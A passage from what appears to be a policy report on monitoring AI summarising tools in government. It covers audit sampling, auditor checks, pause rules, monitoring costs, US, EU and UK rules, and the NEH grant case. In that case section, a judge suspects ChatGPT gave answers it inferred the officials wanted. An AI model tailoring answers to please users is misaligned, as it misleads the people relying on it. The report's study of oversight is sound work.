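*AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a strategy paper from the consultancy Thoughtworks, recommends keeping old versions of prompts, as programmers do with code. It also points out that an auditor who has only the answer can't tell whether the system fetched the wrong page or misread the right one. Norris did not say whether the Home Office's logs include the answers or the model version.

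Suppose monthly failures rise from 12 to 20, and the log records that the provider changed the model on the 11th. If five of 150 summaries failed before that date and 15 of 250 failed afterwards, the rates are 3.3% and 6%. Chance could easily explain the gap, but the office knows which two versions to compare directly. If one proves faulty, the office can use the log to find the cases it handled and correct them without waiting for complaints.

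One drawback of logs is that they contain sensitive personal information. Rao and colleagues also report that logs are hard to keep together when different parts of a system run on different machines, and that some staff use AI tools through personal accounts, which an employer's logs do not cover.

### Who checks the auditors?

If the auditors become stricter, the failure rate on the chart rises even though the tool hasn't changed. The office can detect this by slipping about 20 old summaries into each month's work and comparing the new marks with the original ones.

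A second expert should also mark 40 of the 400 random cases, which must include summaries that passed, without seeing the first auditor's verdict. If the second expert finds two failures among the roughly 39 summaries that the first auditor passed, that would suggest about 20 missed failures in the full sample, more than the 12 that the auditors found. The estimate is rough after one month, but a few months of such results would show that the published rate was far too low. SNAP's federal rechecks serve the same purpose for state reviewers.

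The auditors should not report to the manager whose targets depend on the tool. One workshop participant asked Rao and colleagues how anyone can trust internal monitoring when so many organisations don't comply with rules. Others mentioned Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistic tends to become unreliable once people are under pressure to improve it. If an office rewards a low failure rate, its auditors may mark more leniently.

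### When to pause or withdraw a tool

Participants in the NIST workshops also said it was often unclear what to do when monitoring found a problem. An agency should write down before launch how it will respond to problems, because a manager with a backlog will be tempted to dismiss a warning. It also needs to name someone who can stop the tool without asking permission.

The rules should depend on how severe a failure would be. Bajaj proposes different failure budgets for systems that affect important decisions, systems that serve customers, internal tools and experiments. Abbas and colleagues would add up the costs of harms that can reasonably be priced, such as a refund issued by mistake, and weigh them against the tool's benefits. For severe harms, they would set fixed limits that apply however much the tool saves. The rules in this table illustrate how an office might apply these proposals.

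| Severity | Example | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Misspelt street name | Alarm on either chart | Look for the cause and keep using the tool |
| Serious | Wrong date for losing a job | Alarm on either chart | Double the random sample, and pause if nobody finds the cause within a month |
| Severe | Missing account of violence | Two in one month's random sample, or one with a cause likely to affect other cases | Stop using the tool for that kind of case the same day |

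If the agency tolerates severe failures in 0.1% of summaries and the tool fails at that rate, a monthly sample of 400 will contain two or more by chance about once every 16 months. That is far more often than the three-standard-deviation limit would allow, but some unnecessary pauses are acceptable for failures this serious. If the true rate is 1%, the rule has a 91% chance of stopping the tool in the first month. A rule that stopped the tool after any severe failure in the whole caseload would be unworkable, since even a rate of 1 in 10,000 would trigger it about once a month.

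Pausing the tool can also do harm, because claimants wait longer and staff working alone may make more mistakes than they did with it. To check whether they do, the office could have caseworkers handle 100 randomly chosen cases a month without the tool and have auditors mark the results by the same standard. This would also keep staff in practice for when the tool is unavailable. If the finished work is worse with the tool than without it over several months, the agency should withdraw the tool. It should also withdraw the tool if it stops the audits, since it would no longer know whether the tool was making the work worse.

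Before the system restarts, the new version should pass a test on the regression set and on fresh cases. A month of normal results is not enough evidence, because after a false alarm the next month will probably look normal even if the repair did nothing. The random sample should stay larger than usual for the first few months after the restart.

### What it costs

At half an hour per check, the whole design takes about 805 hours a month.

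| Check | Cases a month | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Severe consequences | 500 | 250 |
| Likely to go wrong | 500 | 250 |
| Random, not already checked | 360 | 180 |
| Additional cases from three small groups | 90 | 45 |
| Cases handled without the tool | 100 | 50 |
| Old cases and second marking | 60 | 30 |
| Total | 1,610 | 805 |

That is the work of nearly six full-time staff, not counting time spent investigating alarms. If the tool saves 23 minutes per case, as caseworkers reported in the Home Office pilot, the office saves about 3,800 hours a month and spends 21% of that on monitoring. But half an hour may be too little to check a summary of a long interview. If auditors need 72 minutes, about as long as caseworkers in the pilot took to review a transcript without the tool, monitoring takes half of the time saved.

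Checking uses up a larger share of the time saved in small offices. An office with 1,000 cases a month would save about 380 hours, but it would still need 400 random checks, which take 200 hours, to run the same chart. It could check 130 cases a month and update the chart every quarter, but a doubling of the failure rate might then go unnoticed for three months or more. Several offices that use the same tool with the same prompt could share one audit team and one overall chart, and each could still check its own most serious cases.

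## What do governments' own rules require, and are they followed?

The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom all have rules or guidance on how public bodies should test and monitor AI. None of them sets a maximum failure rate, requires a confidence interval or specifies how many cases to check. Agencies and their suppliers mostly decide how accurate a system has to be. There is little public evidence on whether agencies follow even these flexible rules, and some of it suggests they don't.

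### The US memorandum

The main US rules are in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which the White House budget office (OMB) issued on 3 April 2025. It directs federal agencies to adopt AI faster, but also to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as people's rights, safety or access to government services. A use can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision.

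Agencies must presume that certain uses are high-impact, including deciding benefit claims, preparing risk assessments in asylum cases, and translating conversations that directly inform a decision. An official can rebut the presumption by giving the agency's chief AI officer written reasons. The words "principal basis" give officials wide scope to do this. An agency could argue that a summary only helps an official to read the file, and that the decision rests on the file itself.

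For high-impact uses, agencies must:

- test the system before using it, in a way that reflects the results they expect in practice;
- write an impact assessment, and have it reviewed by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system;
- monitor the system in use, with periodic human review where feasible, to detect changes in the system, its data or its context;
- train the staff who use it and provide suitable human oversight;
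- give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate;
- collect feedback from users and the public, where appropriate.

An agency that cannot inspect a model can still test it by sending it questions, or by giving test data to the supplier and getting the results back. The second option risks leaking the test cases.

Vought attaches no numbers to these duties. Agencies must have a plan to stop using a high-impact system that is not performing "at an appropriate level", but each agency decides what level is appropriate. An agency could check 20 cases, find no failures and say it had tested the system, even though the true failure rate could be as high as 14%. Agencies must also plan to reassess a system after any update that makes earlier evaluations misleading. They may have to test a new model version to find out whether it is such an update.

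A chief AI officer can waive a safeguard if meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably obstruct critical work. The officer must recertify each waiver every year. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them, though agencies must still apply the safeguards where practicable. Vought doesn't say how small or short a pilot must be, so one could affect thousands of real claims.

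The memorandum gives agencies 365 days to put these safeguards in place, which makes the deadline 3 April 2026. Press accounts differ on the date, possibly because the memorandum also set earlier deadlines for AI strategies and internal policies. Agencies must safely stop using any high-impact system that does not comply.

Most agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses every year. They must also publish summaries of their waivers and of any decisions that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact. They don't have to publish test results, so the public can learn that an agency uses a model but not how often it fails. Vought states that the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a claimant probably could not sue an agency for ignoring it.

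### The EU's AI Act

Unlike the US memorandum, the AI Act is a law that binds suppliers as well as public bodies. Its list of high-risk uses includes deciding who qualifies for essential public benefits and helping officials to examine asylum applications. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy" and suppliers to state the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. Article 9 requires suppliers to test each system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they have set beforehand. This is stricter than the US rule, because a supplier can't decide what counts as a pass after seeing the results. But the supplier still chooses the threshold, and the Act does not require a confidence interval.

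Suppliers must also collect data on how a system performs throughout its lifetime and report serious incidents. A public body that uses the system must:

- assess its effect on fundamental rights before first use;
- assign human oversight to people with the training and authority to do it;
- monitor the system and suspend it if it appears to present a risk;
- keep its logs for at least six months;
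- tell people that a high-risk system is making or helping to make decisions about them.

Under the 2024 text, suppliers must put their instructions in a public EU database, which should let anyone look up the stated accuracy of a benefits tool. The exceptions are asylum, migration and policing tools, which include some of the tools whose mistakes do the most harm. Suppliers don't upload instructions for these, and they register them in a section the public can't see.

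A system on the high-risk list can be exempt from these duties if it only does preparatory work and does not materially influence the decision. One example in the Act's introductory text is file-handling software that processes text. A supplier of a summary tool could try to claim this exemption, much as a US agency could argue that a summary is not the "principal basis" for a decision.

The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as benefits and asylum, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. Until December 2027, a benefits office in the EU has no duty under these articles to test or monitor a language model, although other laws, including data protection law, still apply.

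### The UK's Playbook and transparency records

The UK government's *AI Playbook*, published in February 2025, gives civil servants ten principles, such as knowing a tool's limitations, keeping meaningful human control and managing the tool throughout its life. The Playbook is guidance, so a department does not break the law merely by ignoring it.

Central government departments must also publish a record, under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, for tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. This requirement is set by government policy, not by an Act of Parliament. The form has fields for how the tool works, how people oversee it and which metrics the department used to measure its performance, but it sets no minimum result.

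| | US memorandum | EU AI Act | UK guidance and records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum failure rate | None | None | None |
| Confidence interval | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Pass mark for tests | Agency's judgment | Supplier sets it before testing | None |
| Publication | Inventory, waivers and exemptions | Stated accuracy, but not for asylum or policing | Record that includes performance metrics |

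### Should the rules set a number?

The main argument for a fixed limit is that an agency under pressure to use a tool will tend to judge its results "appropriate". A legal limit would prevent this and give courts, auditors and claimants something definite to check. Governments already set such rules for human work, such as the SNAP rule tying states' costs to their error rates.

The main argument against a single limit on failure rates is that one number can't suit every use. The same limit could be strict or lax depending on how failures are counted, and it would ignore how serious they are. A 5% limit would also ban a tool that fails on 6% of claims, even if staff made errors on 11% without it.

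A tool can also pass a failure limit by luck if the rules don't say how many cases to check. Suppose the limit is 5% and an agency tests 50 cases. Two failures give a rate of 4%, which passes, but the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate runs from 0.5% to 14%. A tool with a true failure rate of 10% has an 11% chance of passing this test.

The law should probably fix the procedure and let each agency choose most of the numbers. Before a test, the agency would publish the unit of failure, the limit for each grade of severity and the number of cases it will check. Afterwards it would publish the result with a confidence interval. An agency could still choose a lax limit, but it would have to defend that choice in public and could not change it after seeing the results. For a few very serious failures, such as omitting an account of torture from an asylum summary, legislators could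 reasonably set the limit themselves.

### Evidence on compliance

The inventories are weak evidence of whether US agencies follow the rules, because each agency compiles its own and decides which of its uses are high-impact. Outside audits are more informative. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) describes a September audit of the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency. The agency has hundreds of uses for AI and has not yet assessed the risks of some of them.

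The audit came out almost six months after the deadline for safeguards on high-impact AI. The tax agency may not have broken the rules, because the unassessed uses may be minor, such as searching internal documents. But until the agency has looked at what a system does and whom it affects, it can't rule out that the system is high-impact.

In the UK, the Home Office's asylum tools have received the most scrutiny. Alsherif and Deen report that the department confirmed, in answer to a parliamentary question, that it had not followed the Playbook's principles. It pointed to the pilots, which ended about two months before the Playbook came out. Both tools went into full use after that, so the pilots' timing is a weak excuse. As of June 2026, neither tool had a transparency record, and the department had published no data protection or equality assessment for them. It had also refused to release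 the summary tool's prompt, which makes it harder for outsiders to repeat any test of the tool.

The lawyers whom Open Rights Group commissioned argue that the department's use of the tools is probably unlawful in several respects. EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims* summarises their reasons:

- **Inquiry.** A public body must take reasonable steps to inform itself before it acts, which lawyers call the *Tameside* duty after a case from the 1970s. The Home Office may therefore have to investigate how accurate the tools are, how they affect decisions, whether they are biased, and whether other methods would save as much time.
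- **Evidence.** Caseworkers must consider all the relevant evidence, and may fail to do so if they rely on a summary. An inaccurate summary could also lead them to decide a claim on a mistake of fact.
- **Fairness.** Applicants have a right to know that the department is using AI on their claims, and to see the summaries so that they can correct them.
- **Data protection and equality.** Interviews contain sensitive details about matters such as religion and sexual orientation. Without a published equality assessment, the department can't show that it has considered whether the tools discriminate.

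The *Tameside* duty may be the closest thing in UK law to a duty to measure a failure rate. But courts usually let a public body decide how much to investigate unless its choice is irrational. A judge might find that the Home Office had done too little, but would be unlikely to tell it how many summaries to check.

The Home Office says that trained caseworkers make the decisions and must read all the evidence. If they do, the arguments about overlooked evidence and mistakes of fact are much weaker. The fairness argument is less affected, since applicants still can't see or correct the summaries. The opinion is legal advice that a campaign group paid for, so it doesn't settle the question as a court ruling would.

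### The cancelled humanities grants

A US court has ruled on a case in which officials adopted a language model's answers. In April 2025, the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholars, museums and archives. The grants were worth over $100 million. McMahon (2026), in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, describes how officials chose them:

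1. President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), among other things. NEH staff rated the grants awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or not applicable.
2. In March 2025, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh took over the review. They worked for DOGE, a White House unit set up to cut spending, and had no experience of government or of awarding grants.
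3. Fox looked for more grants to cancel among those that NEH staff had marked "not applicable". He pasted short grant descriptions into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to start with yes or no and explain in under 120 characters.
4. He combined the answers with the NEH ratings in the lists that the two men used to select grants for cancellation.
5. DOGE sent out the notices over the name of Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman.

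Fox did not define DEI for ChatGPT and admitted he didn't know how it understood the term. Neither man read the grant applications. ChatGPT answered yes for a project to restore a Dutch colonial house in Albany, an edition of ancient Roman laws, and a plan to digitise old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra.

The words "at all" made the threshold very low, and McMahon suspected that ChatGPT was also giving the answers it inferred the men wanted. The men could easily have checked this by rewording the question or by having experts classify a random sample without seeing the model's answers.

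Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, says that DOGE based its cancellation of more than 1,400 grants on ChatGPT's outputs. The judgment supports a smaller number, 1,057, which is how many grants DOGE cancelled because of a supposed link to DEI. The rest had no DEI label, and DOGE cancelled them because the previous administration had awarded them. The lists also drew on NEH staff's own ratings, so even some of the 1,057 cancellations may not have depended on ChatGPT.

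McDonald did not know that Fox had used ChatGPT. On 1 April he asked Fox to spare any grant whose stated rationale showed no connection to DEI, but Fox and Cavanaugh refused. When lawyers later showed him examples, he agreed that some of the rationales made no sense. A human reviewer had therefore noticed that some outputs were wrong but could not correct them. An agency that measures how often its reviewers catch errors should also check that they can change the result.

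On 7 May 2026, McMahon ruled that the cancellations were unlawful for three reasons:

- They violated the First Amendment, because the government withdrew money from people over the viewpoints it believed their work expressed.
- They violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. As Ascher explains, ChatGPT had flagged some projects only because their descriptions mentioned a particular race or gender.
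- DOGE had no legal authority to decide which grants to cancel.

She ordered the government to withdraw the notices and barred it from enforcing them, but did not order it to pay the grants immediately. She is a trial judge, so an appeals court can overturn her ruling.

The government had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon replied that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question, set the criterion and adopted the answers. She found no evidence that Fox or Cavanaugh had meaningfully reviewed ChatGPT's answers, and the government could not name one grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT. She compared the defence to a lawyer blaming AI for invented cases in a court filing. More careful review might have saved some grants, but it probably would not have helped the government's argument, because an official who checks and approves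 an answer adopts it even more clearly.

The cancellations would have violated the First Amendment even if ChatGPT had classified every grant correctly. McMahon held that it did not matter whether a grant really had anything to do with DEI, because the government had cancelled it for that supposed connection. An agency therefore has to establish that it may lawfully ask a question before it measures how often a model gets the answer wrong.

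OMB issued its memorandum on 3 April 2025, as the last of the notices were going out, and gave agencies a year to put its safeguards in place. Those safeguards would probably apply to a similar exercise today, because the model's answers helped determine who lost funding. The agency would have to test the model, get an independent review of its impact assessment and, when appropriate, let grant holders appeal, but it would not have to make the test results public.
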